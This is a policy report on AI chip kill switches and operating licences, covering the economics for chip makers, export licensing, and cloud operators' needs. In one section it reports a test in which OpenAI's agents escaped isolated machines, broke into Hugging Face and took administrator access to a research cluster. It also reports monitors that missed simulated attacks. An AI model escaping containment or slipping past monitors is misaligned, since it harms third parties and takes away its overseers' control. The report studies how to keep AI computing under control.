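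The group spent two months analysing the software and got the trains running. In December 2023, it reported that the software contained hidden conditions for locking a train. According to Railway Supply, one version immobilised any train that had stood idle for more than ten days. Trains often stand idle that long in a workshop but rarely do in daily service. The researchers also found the map coordinates of workshops, including those of Newag's competitors, and a function that was supposed to stop a train after a million kilometres. Other railways then reported similar problems, and ten organisations eventually asked the researchers to look into faults on 29 vehicles.

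The lock on these trains responded to conditions that the train could check without receiving a command, so disconnecting it from outside networks would have made no difference. In a statement quoted by Railway Technology, the researchers said that the software could not even be updated remotely. Hidden firmware in an AI chip could likewise wait for a date or a count of operations, so an owner cannot rule out a kill switch just by keeping the chip offline.

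Newag denies the accusation. In its *Biala ksiega chronologia* (2025), a "white book" giving its side of the dispute, the company blames irregularities in the trains' systems on unauthorised interference by the hackers, and says the hackers endangered passengers. It also accuses them of publishing instructions for hacking railway vehicles, and accuses SPS of damaging the control systems.

The evidence that the code existed is fairly strong. The researchers say they never altered the software and that the trains still run on the original version, and Poland's national computer emergency team considered their findings credible. Techdirt's *Train Maker Sues Hackers For Exposing Dodgy Efforts To Make Train Repairs* reports a criticism from the repair company iFixit that Newag has claimed both that the group modified its software and that it did not. It is less clear who ordered the code and why.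 Newag competes for maintenance work, which gave it an obvious motive, but this does not prove that its managers knew about the code.

Newag has brought two lawsuits. One seeks about $1.7 million for copyright violations and unlawful competition, and the other seeks about $1.36 million for unlawful competition and infringement of personal rights (similar to defamation). Krechetov and Savenkova report in *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* that SPS has been preparing a counterclaim for an apology and the cost of the idle trains, and that Poland's antitrust authority and prosecutors have taken up the matter. No court appears to have ruled yet on who put the code in the trains.

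If the researchers are right, Newag used its control of the software to take work from a competitor, harming the railways and their passengers. A company with sole control of AI chip licences would face similar temptations. If it also sold repairs or rented out computing power, it could delay a rival's licences and blame a technical fault. This would be harder to hide if the conditions for refusing a licence were written down, outsiders could inspect a record of every refusal, and the authoriser's keys were held by someone who does not compete with the chips' owners.

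Newag's copyright claim is based on the researchers copying and decompiling its software without a licence. Nobody could have found the hidden conditions without doing so. The EU's highest court ruled in 2021 that a lawful buyer may decompile a program to correct errors, which should help the defence. People who search AI chips for undisclosed switches would run the same legal risk, so a government that wanted buyers to trust the chips would have good reason to protect such research.

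### Tractors, buses and solar inverters

Buyers also worry about foreign control where nobody has misused it. The evidence in three well-known cases varies a great deal.

In the spring of 2022, Russian troops took 27 farm machines, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealer in Melitopol, an occupied Ukrainian city. CNN reported that spring, largely on the word of an unnamed local businessman, that some of the machines had travelled more than a thousand kilometres to Chechnya, where the thieves found that they had been locked remotely. The owners could follow the journey by GPS. According to CNN's source, the thieves were looking for a way around the lock and could still sell the machines for parts. Most people outside Russia welcomed the story, but it also made farmers elsewhere aware that someone could lock machines they had paid for, though nobody showed that this had happened.

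In 2025, Ruter, the public transport authority for Oslo, tested two electric buses in a disused mine, away from outside signals. One was made by the Chinese company Yutong and the other by the Dutch company VDL. Ruter found that Yutong could access its bus over the mobile network to update software and diagnose faults, including access to the control system for the battery and power supply. In theory, Yutong could therefore stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus could not receive updates remotely. Ruter did not find that Yutong had ever stopped a bus or planned to, and nobody could have steered one from China. Yutong said it followed local laws and used data from its buses for maintenance and improvements.

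The evidence about solar inverters is weaker. Inverters convert the current from solar panels into the form that the electricity grid uses, and many connect to the internet for updates. In May 2025, Reuters reported that American experts had taken apart some Chinese-made inverters and found communication devices, including cellular radios, that the product documents did not mention. Such a radio could bypass the firewalls that electricity companies install, and officials feared that someone might use it to destabilise a grid. However, Reuters relied on two unnamed people and did not identify the makers or say how many inverters the experts had examined, and nobody showed what the radios were for. There was even less public evidence for Chinese officials' fears about NVIDIA's H20 that summer.

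Reuters reported one shutdown, in November 2024, when someone in China disabled solar inverters in the United States and elsewhere. It led to a dispute between two suppliers, Deye and Sol-Ark. As with the Polish trains, the known harm seems to have come from commercial rivalry, although the public discussion was mostly about sabotage by a hostile state.

Buyers and governments have acted on what a supplier could do, without proof that it intended to. Ruter kept its Yutong buses but announced stricter security requirements for future purchases, along with firewalls and a way to inspect updates before they reach a bus. Lithuania's parliament voted in November 2024, six months before the report about hidden radios, to block Chinese remote access to larger solar, wind and battery installations. Both wanted to keep the equipment and control the connection. The owner of an AI chip under an operating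 licence would not have that option, because the chip would soon stop working if it were cut off from its authoriser.

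## What would a chip maker gain or lose?

A buyer who needs someone else's permission to run a chip has a reason to look for one that doesn't require it. The lost sales could easily cost a chip maker more than building the switch. The chip maker would want something in return, and governments control the most valuable things it could ask for.

### Costs and gains

A chip maker would have to pay engineers to build the licence check and verify that it blocks unlicensed use without ever stopping a chip that has a valid licence. The check would take up a little chip area, and a sealed design would need a security processor and an enclosure for every chip. Once the chips were on sale, the maker or another authoriser would have to run a licence service around the clock, with support staff for customers whose renewals failed. If a fault in the service stopped a customer's chips, the maker might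 owe compensation. The maker would also lose any foreign buyers who decided not to depend on an American authoriser.

The largest possible gain is permission to export chips that the US government would otherwise block. Approval might also come faster. BIS reviews some chip exports shipment by shipment, which Tao Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* describes as cumbersome for officials and companies. Burga, who also co-wrote the CNAS working paper, would instead have BIS approve a secure chip once and apply that approval to every identical copy.

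Reducing smuggling is a less obvious gain, because the maker has usually been paid for a smuggled chip. Caro (2026), in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, argues that NVIDIA grew by selling to everyone without needing to know where its chips ended up. In the financial year that ended in January 2025, customers billed in Singapore accounted for $23.7 billion of its sales, or 18 per cent of revenue, but products shipped there accounted for less than 2 per cent. NVIDIA said that customers used Singapore to centralise their invoices. The gap shows how little could be learned from NVIDIA's accounts about where its chips were, though it is not evidence of smuggling.

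The maker would therefore lose some sales if a switch stopped smuggling, unless lawful buyers took the chips instead. The known cases are small by NVIDIA's standards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, about 0.04 per cent of what NVIDIA's data-centre business now earns in a year. The total is presumably much larger, but nobody outside the trade can measure it.

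Less smuggling would benefit the maker mainly by lowering its legal risk. A letter to NVIDIA that the Senate Banking Committee published in June 2026 quotes the company's warning to investors that violations could lead to fines, criminal sanctions against its officers or employees, and prohibitions on its business. A company breaks the export rules if it knows that a sale will lead to a violation, so tracking chips could increase its legal risk by giving it that knowledge. But the letter also points out that officials may treat deliberately ignoring signs of a violation as an aggravating factor. A licensing system would at least let the maker act on what it learned by refusing to renew the licences of missing chips.

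Other gains look smaller. A maker could use the licence system to sell extra features, but Intel's customers showed little enthusiasm for paying to unlock hardware they already owned. Castro's claim that governance features would add no value for customers is probably too strong. The CNAS working paper notes that leading AI developers want better physical security to protect their models from theft, and much of the work needed to stop an owner from tampering with a licence check would also help prevent such theft. Customers might pay for that protection, though they could buy it without a kill switch.

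A kill switch might also help a chip maker win government contracts. Defence products already use hardware-enabled mechanisms widely, and a military buyer might pay more for a chip that would be useless to whoever captured it. But the maker could leave the switch out of its other products, so these contracts would do little to spread it.

### When would a maker adopt it voluntarily?

A maker would have a commercial reason to adopt a kill switch without being forced to if:

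*m* × extra permitted sales + other gains > engineering and running costs + *m* × expected lost sales

Here *m* is the gross margin, the share of each sale left after production costs. Sales are multiplied by *m* because a maker that loses a sale also avoids the cost of making the chip. Every term compares how the maker would do with the switch and how it would probably do without it. So if the government is about to restrict exports, sales that the switch would protect count as "extra", even though the maker already has them today.

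NVIDIA reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, and a gross margin of 74.8 per cent for the whole company. Data-centre products brought in 93 per cent of its revenue, so their margin is unlikely to be very different. Four quarters at that rate give:

4 × $107.6 billion = $430.4 billion in sales a year

1% × $430.4 billion = $4.3 billion in lost sales

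74.8% × $4.3 billion = $3.2 billion in lost gross profit

NVIDIA does not publish what a licensing system would cost to engineer. Assuming it took 500 engineers, at $500,000 each a year, for four years, the longest estimate for a leading firm in CNAS's 2024 report, the project would cost $1 billion, or $250 million a year. Losing 1 per cent of sales would cost NVIDIA about thirteen times that annual amount, so a single year of lost profit would be about three times the cost of the whole project.

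The result does not depend much on the assumed engineering budget. Engineering would cost as much as the lost profit only if NVIDIA spent $3.2 billion on it every year, almost 9 per cent of the company's total operating expenses at the latest quarter's rate. At the assumed budget, losing 0.08 per cent of data-centre sales would match the cost of the engineers.

The other costs can be larger. The table adds rough figures for them, all of them illustrative except the first.

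| Item | Cost in a year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Losing 1% of data-centre sales | $3.2 billion | Latest quarter's sales and margin, times four |
| Engineering | $0.25 billion | 500 engineers at $500,000 each |
| Licence service and support | $0.1 billion | 200 staff at $500,000 each |
| One day's failure of the licence service | $0.24 billion | A year's sales of hardware standing idle, with a five-year life |
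| Security hardware in every product | $5.4 billion | 5% added to production costs |

The figure for a failed licence service covers only the wasted hardware, not the business customers would lose while their machines were off. The contract would determine how much of the loss the maker had to pay. Even so, a one-day outage could cost the maker and its customers about as much as a year of engineering.

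The last row changes the answer for sealed designs, whose security hardware Aarne and Petrie put at about 5 per cent of the chip's cost. At NVIDIA's margin, producing $430 billion worth of goods costs about $108 billion, and 5 per cent of that is more than the profit on 1 per cent of sales. This probably overstates the expense, because NVIDIA's production costs also include networking equipment and other parts that would not need sealing. NVIDIA could recover even the full amount by raising prices by about 1.3 per cent. Still, a maker considering a sealed processor would have to worry about the price of parts, whereas one considering licensing in firmware would have to worry almost entirely about how customers react.

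Customers with headquarters in the United States provide more than two-thirds of NVIDIA's revenue, according to Caro. If the same is true of its data-centre sales, a fall of about 3 per cent in sales to foreign customers would cause a 1 per cent loss overall. That seems a small drop to expect from a feature that lets another country's government, or a company answering to it, decide whether a data centre runs. Some American customers might object too.

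There are also reasons to expect a smaller loss. Developers have written their programs for CUDA, NVIDIA's software for using its chips, and Caro notes that AMD sold similar hardware for years without winning them over. A shortage would also protect NVIDIA. If it can sell every chip its suppliers can make, a chip that one buyer refuses will go to another, and the expected loss is close to zero. NVIDIA's sales doubled in a year, and its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the latest quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of its filing. A company growing that fast could probably absorb some refusals, but a buyer who starts writing software for a rival's chips during the shortage might not come back afterwards.

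The inequality depends mostly on how many sales a chip maker would lose. Castro predicts that kill switches would make American chips less competitive but has not estimated the lost sales, and neither have the advocates of licensing.

### Going first

If only one chip maker adopted a switch, it would risk losing customers to all its competitors, including American ones. Suppose, again for illustration, that NVIDIA went first and 3 per cent of its data-centre sales moved elsewhere, two-thirds to AMD and other American firms and one-third to Huawei, which designs AI chips in China. NVIDIA would lose $9.7 billion in gross profit a year. The US government would gain little from the sales that went to other American firms, because those buyers would be using chips without a switch.

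If a law required the switch in every American chip, buyers could no longer avoid it by moving from NVIDIA to AMD. NVIDIA's loss would fall to the third that went to Huawei, or $3.2 billion. A mandate would matter even more to a smaller firm such as AMD, which has no equivalent of CUDA to keep its customers and could easily lose them to NVIDIA if it added the switch alone. A maker might therefore privately welcome a mandate for a switch it would never add voluntarily.

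American law would not require Huawei to add the same switch. Huawei could advertise chips that the U.S. government can't turn off, and the more American firms the mandate covered, the more those chips would stand out. Castro worries that revenue diverted to foreign competitors would fund their research instead of American research, so a small loss of sales now could lead to a larger one later.

CNAS shares this fear but reaches almost the opposite conclusion. Its working paper points out that today's export controls already give foreign firms a reason to remove American companies from their supply chains. If chips had better built-in controls, the government could exempt harmless buyers from those restrictions, and American firms might win back some of that business. Whether a switch would drive customers towards Huawei or away from it therefore depends on how far the government loosens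 export controls in exchange. If it mandated a switch and kept the existing restrictions, foreign buyers would face the disadvantages of both.

### Export permission as a reward

The main proposal for giving chip makers a net gain is conditional export licensing, in which the government relaxes its restrictions on chips with approved security features. BIS itself raised the idea in October 2023, when it tightened controls on AI chips. It asked for "hardware-based technical solutions" that could limit the training of large AI models with worrying capabilities, and said it could then exempt chips that had them.

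RAND tried to answer that request in a January 2024 paper that proposed offline licensing and a "fixed set". In a fixed set, a chip can exchange data only with approved chips, or only up to a maximum rate. A company could then export small clusters, or devices such as games consoles, without worrying that a buyer would combine thousands of them into a supercomputer. Even Castro, who rejects both ideas, considers the fixed set much narrower and less controversial. It might earn a maker an exemption without giving anyone the power to stop the chip, which would weaken the case for a kill switch.

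The CNAS working paper recommended the same incentive in December 2024. It proposed that the Commerce Department define a set of features and promise not to apply *new* restrictions to hardware that had them. It also recommended public funding for research, through the defence research agency DARPA and other programmes, to reduce engineering costs. By the arithmetic above, the research funding would help far less than the promise.

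Burga worked out a version in enough detail to test. His starting point was a January 2025 rule that divided the world into three tiers. In the middle tier, a single company could import up to 1,700 H100s, or an equivalent amount of computing power, each year without an export licence. Burga considered this a gift to smugglers, who can set up a shell company within days for a few thousand dollars. His proposal had two parts:

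- In less trusted countries, including India, Malaysia and Singapore, BIS would cut the limit to 200 chips a year for each company.
- If the chips had a new "High Security" certification, the limit would stay at 1,700.

Certification would let a chip maker sell up to 1,500 more chips to each company. Burga values 1,700 chips at $42.5 million, or $25,000 each, so certification would be worth up to $37.5 million in sales per customer. To make up for a 1 per cent loss of sales and the assumed engineering budget, NVIDIA would need about $4.6 billion in extra sales, or 124 companies buying their full allowance every year. That many customers might exist across so many countries, but the reward is modest because the exemption was designed for small orders. Certification could be worth much more if the same condition applied to the largest data-centre projects.

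The proposal works by tightening restrictions on chips without the certification, so it is less voluntary than it sounds. Burga presents this as an advantage for national security, because the restrictions would be no looser than before if somebody later found a way around the security features. But a maker would have to choose between losing some existing sales and paying to keep them, so it would have good reason to lobby against the plan.

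His draft rule might not produce a kill switch either. To earn the certification, a chip would have to let BIS verify that it had not moved to a forbidden country, or it would have to become much less useful for certain purposes, for instance when someone revoked its operating licence. The draft joins these two requirements with "and/or", so a maker could qualify with location checks alone, which today's chips can already support. It would then have no reason to build the second feature, which costs more and which customers like less. A government that wanted operating licences would have to offer a separate, larger reward for them.

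#### Would the reward be reliable?

Burga's precedent is a 2016 BIS exemption that let companies send sensitive data abroad without the usual export restrictions if they encrypted it to a high standard. All the major American cloud providers now offer services that meet the standard and advertise that they do. The example shows that BIS can reward a security feature and that industry will respond. But customers wanted their data encrypted anyway, and most do not want a kill switch. The government's 1996 offer to relax export limits for companies that developed key recovery is a closer match, and it failed.

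BIS would also keep much discretion. Burga thinks BIS cannot write exact specifications for technology that does not exist yet, and proposes that each company prove its design is secure enough. This suits an agency with few staff, but the company would have to spend the money before learning whether it had passed. If NVIDIA put its chance of approval at one-half, it would need the prospect of 248 full-allowance customers instead of 124. BIS could also revoke the certification if somebody broke the mechanism. The maker would then lose the reward after it had already paid for the switch and lost the customers who disliked it.

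Policy may change faster than a maker can design a chip. In May 2025, four months after publishing the three-tier rule, the Commerce Department announced plans to scrap it. Even on CNAS's shortest estimate for building a secure licensing module, a chip maker that started work in January 2025 to earn Burga's exemption would have lost that reward long before finishing the design.

A chip maker has little reason to pay for a kill switch if it expects the government to permit exports without one. In December 2025, President Donald Trump decided to allow sales to China of the H200, which has no kill switch. That permission was worth little at first, since NVIDIA had sold no H200s to China two months later, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In November 2026, NVIDIA was still assuming no revenue from data-centre computing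 products in China for its next quarter. The "extra permitted sales" in the inequality must therefore be sales that buyers want to make and their own governments will allow.

Burga's scheme would exclude China and Russia because a determined state might defeat the security features. A chip maker's rewards would therefore have to come from friendly and neutral countries, where many buyers already face lighter restrictions.

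### What the industry has said and done

The American chip industry has lobbied much more about tracking than about shutdown. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The bill required companies to verify where their exported chips were, and lawmakers said the technology for this existed. That August, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, said officials were discussing software or physical changes to chips for "better location-tracking", Taipei Times reported.

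The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." The version a House committee passed that month calls only for "feasible and appropriate" techniques, according to the text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). That wording partly addresses the objection, but companies and officials could still disagree about what is feasible.

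Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman who co-sponsors the bill and once designed chips, says NVIDIA took a different position in private. In November 2026, he told MIT Technology Review that the company's representatives had answered technical questions about the bill with "yeah, of course we can do this." Foster conceded that they "never put anything in writing", and NVIDIA did not reply when the magazine asked it to confirm his account. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises the interview.

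Foster wants the bill to pass, but a fair amount of other evidence supports his account. Independent experts told Reuters in 2025 that much of the technology for tracking was already in NVIDIA's chips. That December, Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) reported that NVIDIA had built and privately demonstrated software that could indicate which country a chip was in. Customers would choose whether to install it. The association and NVIDIA's staff may both have been sincere, because the association speaks for many companies, and some of their chips may lack NVIDIA's security features.

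By the end of 2026, NVIDIA had gone beyond offering an optional tool and announced that neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) based outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software to prove where their chips were (Stanciuc, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, 30 November 2026). NVIDIA also created the post of chief compliance officer.

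The timing suggests that political and legal pressure had changed NVIDIA's calculation. In May 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion." On 3 December 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing NVIDIA's chips, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he presented Fleet Intelligence as a way to detect and prevent smuggling, but said that no company could stop it alone.

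NVIDIA must have judged that it could impose tracking on some foreign customers without losing too many of them. This is the closest thing so far to a real test of the inequality, but it is too early to see any effect on sales, and tracking is a much milder feature than a kill switch.

AI developers do not always share the chip makers' interests. In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, left the Information Technology Industry Council, a large trade association in Washington, in a dispute over chips. Curi (2026), in *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips*, described the dispute as a fight over national security. A company that buys chips gains nothing from a chip maker's extra exports, and may lose if those exports go to its competitors. Some of NVIDIA's customers may therefore side with politicians who want stricter controls, at least while the controls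 apply only to chips sold abroad.

None of this shows that NVIDIA would accept an operating licence or considers one feasible. Its public position on kill switches is still David Reber's flat refusal from 2025. Foster has wanted both to track chips and to keep unlicensed ones from starting up from the start, and Reuters reported in 2025 that he was planning a bill to do both. The Chip Security Act took up only the tracking. Foster now says he will introduce a stricter bill in the new year that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU.

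## What would cloud providers and data centre owners need?

The companies that run AI chips can already stop them. A cloud provider can suspend a customer's account, which ends that customer's access and frees the machines for others. Its staff can switch off a single server through the management controller, a small separate computer on the server's main board that keeps working when the server has crashed. They can also cut the power to a rack or a whole building.

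Cloud contracts give providers wide freedom to use these powers. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, can suspend a customer as soon as it gives notice if it reasonably decides that the customer's use is a security risk, may be fraudulent or could expose someone to legal liability. It can also end the contract immediately to comply with a government request. Google may suspend a cloud project without warning if a breach of its rules creates a security emergency. A government can therefore ask a cooperative provider to cut off one customer without affecting the others.

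A switch in the chip would extend control to smuggled or stolen chips and to operators who refuse to cooperate. Petrie accepts in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that direct physical control of data centres is the most straightforward way to govern AI computing. He proposes the switch because many chips end up where nobody has that control.

An honest operator would gain much less. The switch might deter chip theft, and it might help if an AI system took over the tools that staff use to stop machines. OpenAI came fairly close to such a takeover in July 2026.

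### What OpenAI built for itself

During a cybersecurity test that month, OpenAI's AI agents escaped their isolated machines and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Administrators can normally start and stop the work on a cluster, so this was the kind of danger Richard Ho had in mind when he called for hardware kill switches.

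OpenAI could still stop the agents, but it noticed the danger late. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using an unauthorised message board. By 11 July, the agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers, and OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, after a security alert. A switch in the chips would not have helped during those eight days, because the people who could have used it did not know they needed to. OpenAI later found that its newer monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

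Detection is a problem for other companies too. Anthropic tested its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. Axios reported that the monitoring caught only eight of the attacks in all ten tests and did not catch 20 of them in any test.

OpenAI's response relied on software and staff. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. Staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so a dangerous run could continue for about an hour after the first sign of trouble. OpenAI eventually wants the most severe cases to trigger a shutdown without waiting for a person.

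OpenAI has also shown that it will stop profitable or important work. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes how the company withdrew an internal model after unwanted behaviour and later restored limited access. OpenAI says that after the July break-in it paused some training of its newest models for two weeks and did not restart its largest planned training run until 28 August. It reviewed the paused work job by job and gave priority to safety research when moving jobs to more secure systems. A switch that stopped whole chips could have delayed that research too.

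OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing as the work it monitors, though the share varies a lot. An operator with 100,000 accelerators running AI models would therefore need about 20,000 more, which would cost $1.44 million a day at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour each. OpenAI's willingness to bear such costs suggests that operators might accept an expensive safety measure if they kept control of it.

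Outsiders still have to trust the operator to use its own controls. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* that OpenAI described its plans to two members of Congress in September but declined to hand over the logs from July. A regulator that issued operating licences could stop the chips without OpenAI's agreement, but it might not know when to do so if it lacked such logs.

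### How long should a licence last?

Operators and their trade associations have said much more about chip tracking than about operating licences. Judging by their contracts and their objections to tracking, they would probably ask for continuity of service above all.

Suppose a cloud provider rents out 100,000 accelerators around the clock at $3 an hour. If a licence failure stops them all, it loses:

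100,000 × $3 × 24 = $7.2 million a day

A missing licence has the same effect on a chip whether the authoriser has refused to issue it or a network cable has broken. The time left on the current licence is therefore both the longest outage the operator can withstand and the delay before a deliberate shutdown takes effect. The table assumes that the operator renews each licence when half its term remains.

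| | One-day licence | Thirty-day licence |
|---|---|---|
| Time left when renewals stop | 12 to 24 hours | 15 to 30 days |
| Rental lost in a three-day outage | $14.4 million to $18 million | None |
| Computing still possible after a refusal | 1.2 million to 2.4 million accelerator-hours | 36 million to 72 million accelerator-hours |

Any operator would prefer the thirty-day licence, but a regulator that wanted to act in an emergency would need something close to the one-day licence. OpenAI's two-week training pause, for example, would have ended before a refusal to renew a thirty-day licence stopped any chips. With a licence as short as a day, the operator would need a very reliable renewal service.

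Even with thirty-day licences, an operator would still lose some money during an outage of the licence service if its chips used Petrie's security blocks, small circuits that each need a new licence after a restart. If 1 per cent of the chips restarted each day during a ten-day outage, about 10,000 would be idle by the end, and the operator would have lost roughly $3.6 million in rent.

A power failure would put more load on the authoriser, because the whole site would need new licences at once. With 1,000 blocks on each chip, 100,000 chips would need 100 million licences. Under Petrie's assumptions, routine licensing for a million chips requires 23,000 signatures a second. An authoriser limited to that rate would take 72 minutes to issue the site's licences, even if it did nothing else. The operator would lose another $360,000 during that time, so it would probably want the authoriser to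 keep plenty of spare capacity.

A grace period would soften these failures. NVIDIA already sells licences for software that lets virtual machines (simulated computers that share one physical server) use its data-centre GPUs. According to NVIDIA's *Client Licensing User Guide*, a GPU without a licence starts at full capability, and the software then reduces its performance over time. An AI chip with an expired licence could likewise run at half speed for a few days. That would roughly halve the operator's losses during an outage, but it would also let an operator whose licence had been deliberately withheld keep computing at half speed for those days.

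NVIDIA's customers can also adjust licence timing. By default, a virtual machine that shuts down improperly keeps its licence for seven days, and NVIDIA (2025) advises customers to shorten this period if it leaves too few licences for other machines. A regulator could hardly let operators choose how long its licences last.

### Who would pay for an outage?

Lost rent may be the smaller part of the bill. In AWS's *Amazon Compute Service Level Agreement*, the company offers customers credit towards future bills when its machines are unavailable. A machine that is down for one day in a thirty-day month is available 96.7 per cent of the time, which earns a credit of 30 per cent of its monthly bill. If those terms applied to all 100,000 accelerators, a one-day failure would cost:

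29 × $7.2 million = $208.8 million in bills for the rest of the month

30% × $208.8 million = $62.6 million in credits

The credits would be almost nine times the lost rent, but AWS might not owe them. The agreement excludes failures caused by factors outside AWS's reasonable control, and a breakdown at an outside authoriser could well qualify. AWS would have a much weaker excuse if it had forgotten to renew.

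The agreement also counts a machine as unavailable only when it has lost its external connection. A server whose accelerator has stopped working might therefore count as available as long as its network connection works, and the customer would still have to pay for it. AWS could still offer credit at its discretion, but its main customer contract rules out most other claims for unavailability or lost profits.

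AWS did not write these terms for operating licences, so we can only infer how they would apply. Large customers would presumably ask for a clause covering licence failures. A cloud provider that agreed to one would want matching compensation from the authoriser. A chip maker in that role might offer it up to a limit, much as AWS limits its own liability to what the customer paid over the previous twelve months. A government regulator seems less likely to agree.

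Customers would also want to know what happens if the authoriser stops licensing the provider. AWS can already end a contract immediately if it loses its relationship with a company whose technology it uses to provide the service. Under similar terms, a dispute between a cloud provider and its authoriser could leave customers without computing power or a notice period in which to move their work.

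### Sites with no network link

Some data centres stay off the internet for security. In its objections to the Chip Security Act, the bill on tracking exported chips, the technology trade association TechNet argued that continuous location checks assume a network connection that many secure sites lack "by design". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replied that companies could use periodic on-site audits instead.

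An audit can establish where a chip is, but a chip under an operating licence also needs regular renewals. Delivering the renewals by hand would be practical if they were monthly, but very inconvenient if they were daily.

The design of the switch affects what data has to leave the site. An operator can load Petrie's firmware licences in advance, but his security blocks must first send out new random numbers. He estimates about 10 kilobytes of these, presumably for each chip. A site with 100,000 chips would then have to send out about a gigabyte at every renewal. Petrie acknowledges that operators may fear this data could carry secrets out, and the fear is reasonable because well-encrypted data looks just like random numbers.

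NVIDIA's existing software licensing is an example of a convenient arrangement. A customer can run a licence server inside its own data centre, with no connection to NVIDIA, and load the licences by hand. The file that supplies the licences is valid for three years. NVIDIA supports groups of up to nine servers, so that another takes over if one fails. A machine with no network connection can read its licence from a file on its own disk.

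Local licence servers that can keep chips running for up to three years would suit operators, but they would defeat much of the purpose of a kill switch, because a smuggler could take the server along with the chips. A regulator could allow local servers only at sites it inspected, or supply each server with only a few weeks' worth of licences at a time. The site would then depend on regular visits or deliveries, which is still less risky for the operator than depending on a network connection it does not want.

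### Customers' data and the right to appeal

A licence scheme need not reveal what customers are doing. Petrie's firmware design counts only clock cycles, so a renewal request would show little more than which chip had been running and for how long. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund points out that operators already track the power use and temperature of every GPU. Those measurements can reveal more about a customer's work than a clock-cycle count, though operators do not normally have to give them to a government.

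More selective switches, such as flexHEG's guarantee processor, would need more information. Petrie suggests that later versions of his security blocks could permit only certain AI models or approved jobs, and keep a record of the computing they had allowed. Customers would have to trust the authoriser with part of their business plans, or trust the hardware to check the work without passing on the details.

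Cloud companies' trade associations have already objected to a milder idea than a kill switch. In DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council criticised a version of the bill that raised the possibility of "workload verification methods". He argued that even hinting at a duty to report customers' tasks to the US government would worry buyers in friendly countries.

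A legal duty of that kind might not break existing contracts. AWS promises not to disclose customers' content to governments except when necessary to comply with the law or a binding order. It also promises to tell the customer about any such order unless the law forbids it. Operators would probably want a licensing law to preserve at least the customer's right to be told.

They would also want a chance to appeal before their chips stopped. Google aims to answer appeals against a project's suspension within two business days. With a one-day licence, an operator would lose most of its service during that wait. It might be sensible for the authoriser to keep renewing the licence during an appeal unless it declared an emergency. Operators would probably also want a say in who holds the keys, since the key holder would decide whether they could stay in business.

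### Companies that design their own chips

Google, Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI design AI chips for use in their own services. They could add a switch without persuading an outside company to buy the chips. But if the same company ran the chips and held the keys, the switch would only duplicate powers the company already had and would not restrain it.

Google and Amazon also rent their chips to cloud customers. Those customers already rely on the provider to keep the machines running, so a licence the provider controlled would add little to their dependence. If a government held the keys, customers would face a new risk, and the provider would have to persuade them to accept it.

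OpenAI has a better commercial reason to want a switch, because Microsoft and other partners will run the data centres that house its Jalapeño chips. A licence could stop the chips from working if someone stole them or a partner used them without permission. The partners would presumably want the same assurances about outages and compensation as any other operator.

OpenAI took nine months to get its Jalapeño chip from a first design to one ready for manufacture, half the shortest time CNAS estimated for building a licensing module. A company that works this fast could try a switch in one generation of chips and correct its mistakes in the next. OpenAI already had sample Jalapeño chips running in June 2026, so a switch built into the silicon would probably have to wait for a later generation, unless the design already contains one that hasn't been announced.

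## Which technical standards exist, and which are missing?

Chip makers already share standards for checking a chip's identity and firmware and reporting the result to others. They share far fewer standards for giving a chip permission to run and stopping it when that permission ends. If each maker invented its own licence, regulators and cloud providers would have to run a separate system for every brand of chip.

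### What a switch could build on

The oldest of these standards is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security processor in nearly every new PC. As the computer starts, each piece of software takes a fingerprint of the next before running it, and the TPM stores the results. It can sign this record for an outside party, or withhold an encryption key if the record is wrong. Version 2.0 can also attach conditions to a key, such as a time limit or another party's signature, which comes close to an operating licence. But a TPM controls only the keys it holds. In an AI server it usually sits on the main board and reports on the ordinary processor, so an operator could move the AI chips to another server and leave the TPM behind.

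The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) lets components inside a computer check one another. DMTF, an industry standards group, published the first version in 2019. One component asks another for its certificate, then checks its identity and firmware by attestation. The two can then agree on keys and encrypt what they send each other. A guarantee processor could use the same exchange to confirm that nobody has swapped its AI chip.

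Caliptra and OpenTitan are open root-of-trust designs. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA launched Caliptra in 2022 as a block that a company can build into a larger chip. Google and the British non-profit lowRISC announced OpenTitan in 2019, at first as a separate security chip, and production began in 2025. According to Ansari, the flexHEG designers recommend designs like these as the basis for a guarantee processor. These designs would still need the licence check and a means of blocking the AI chip.

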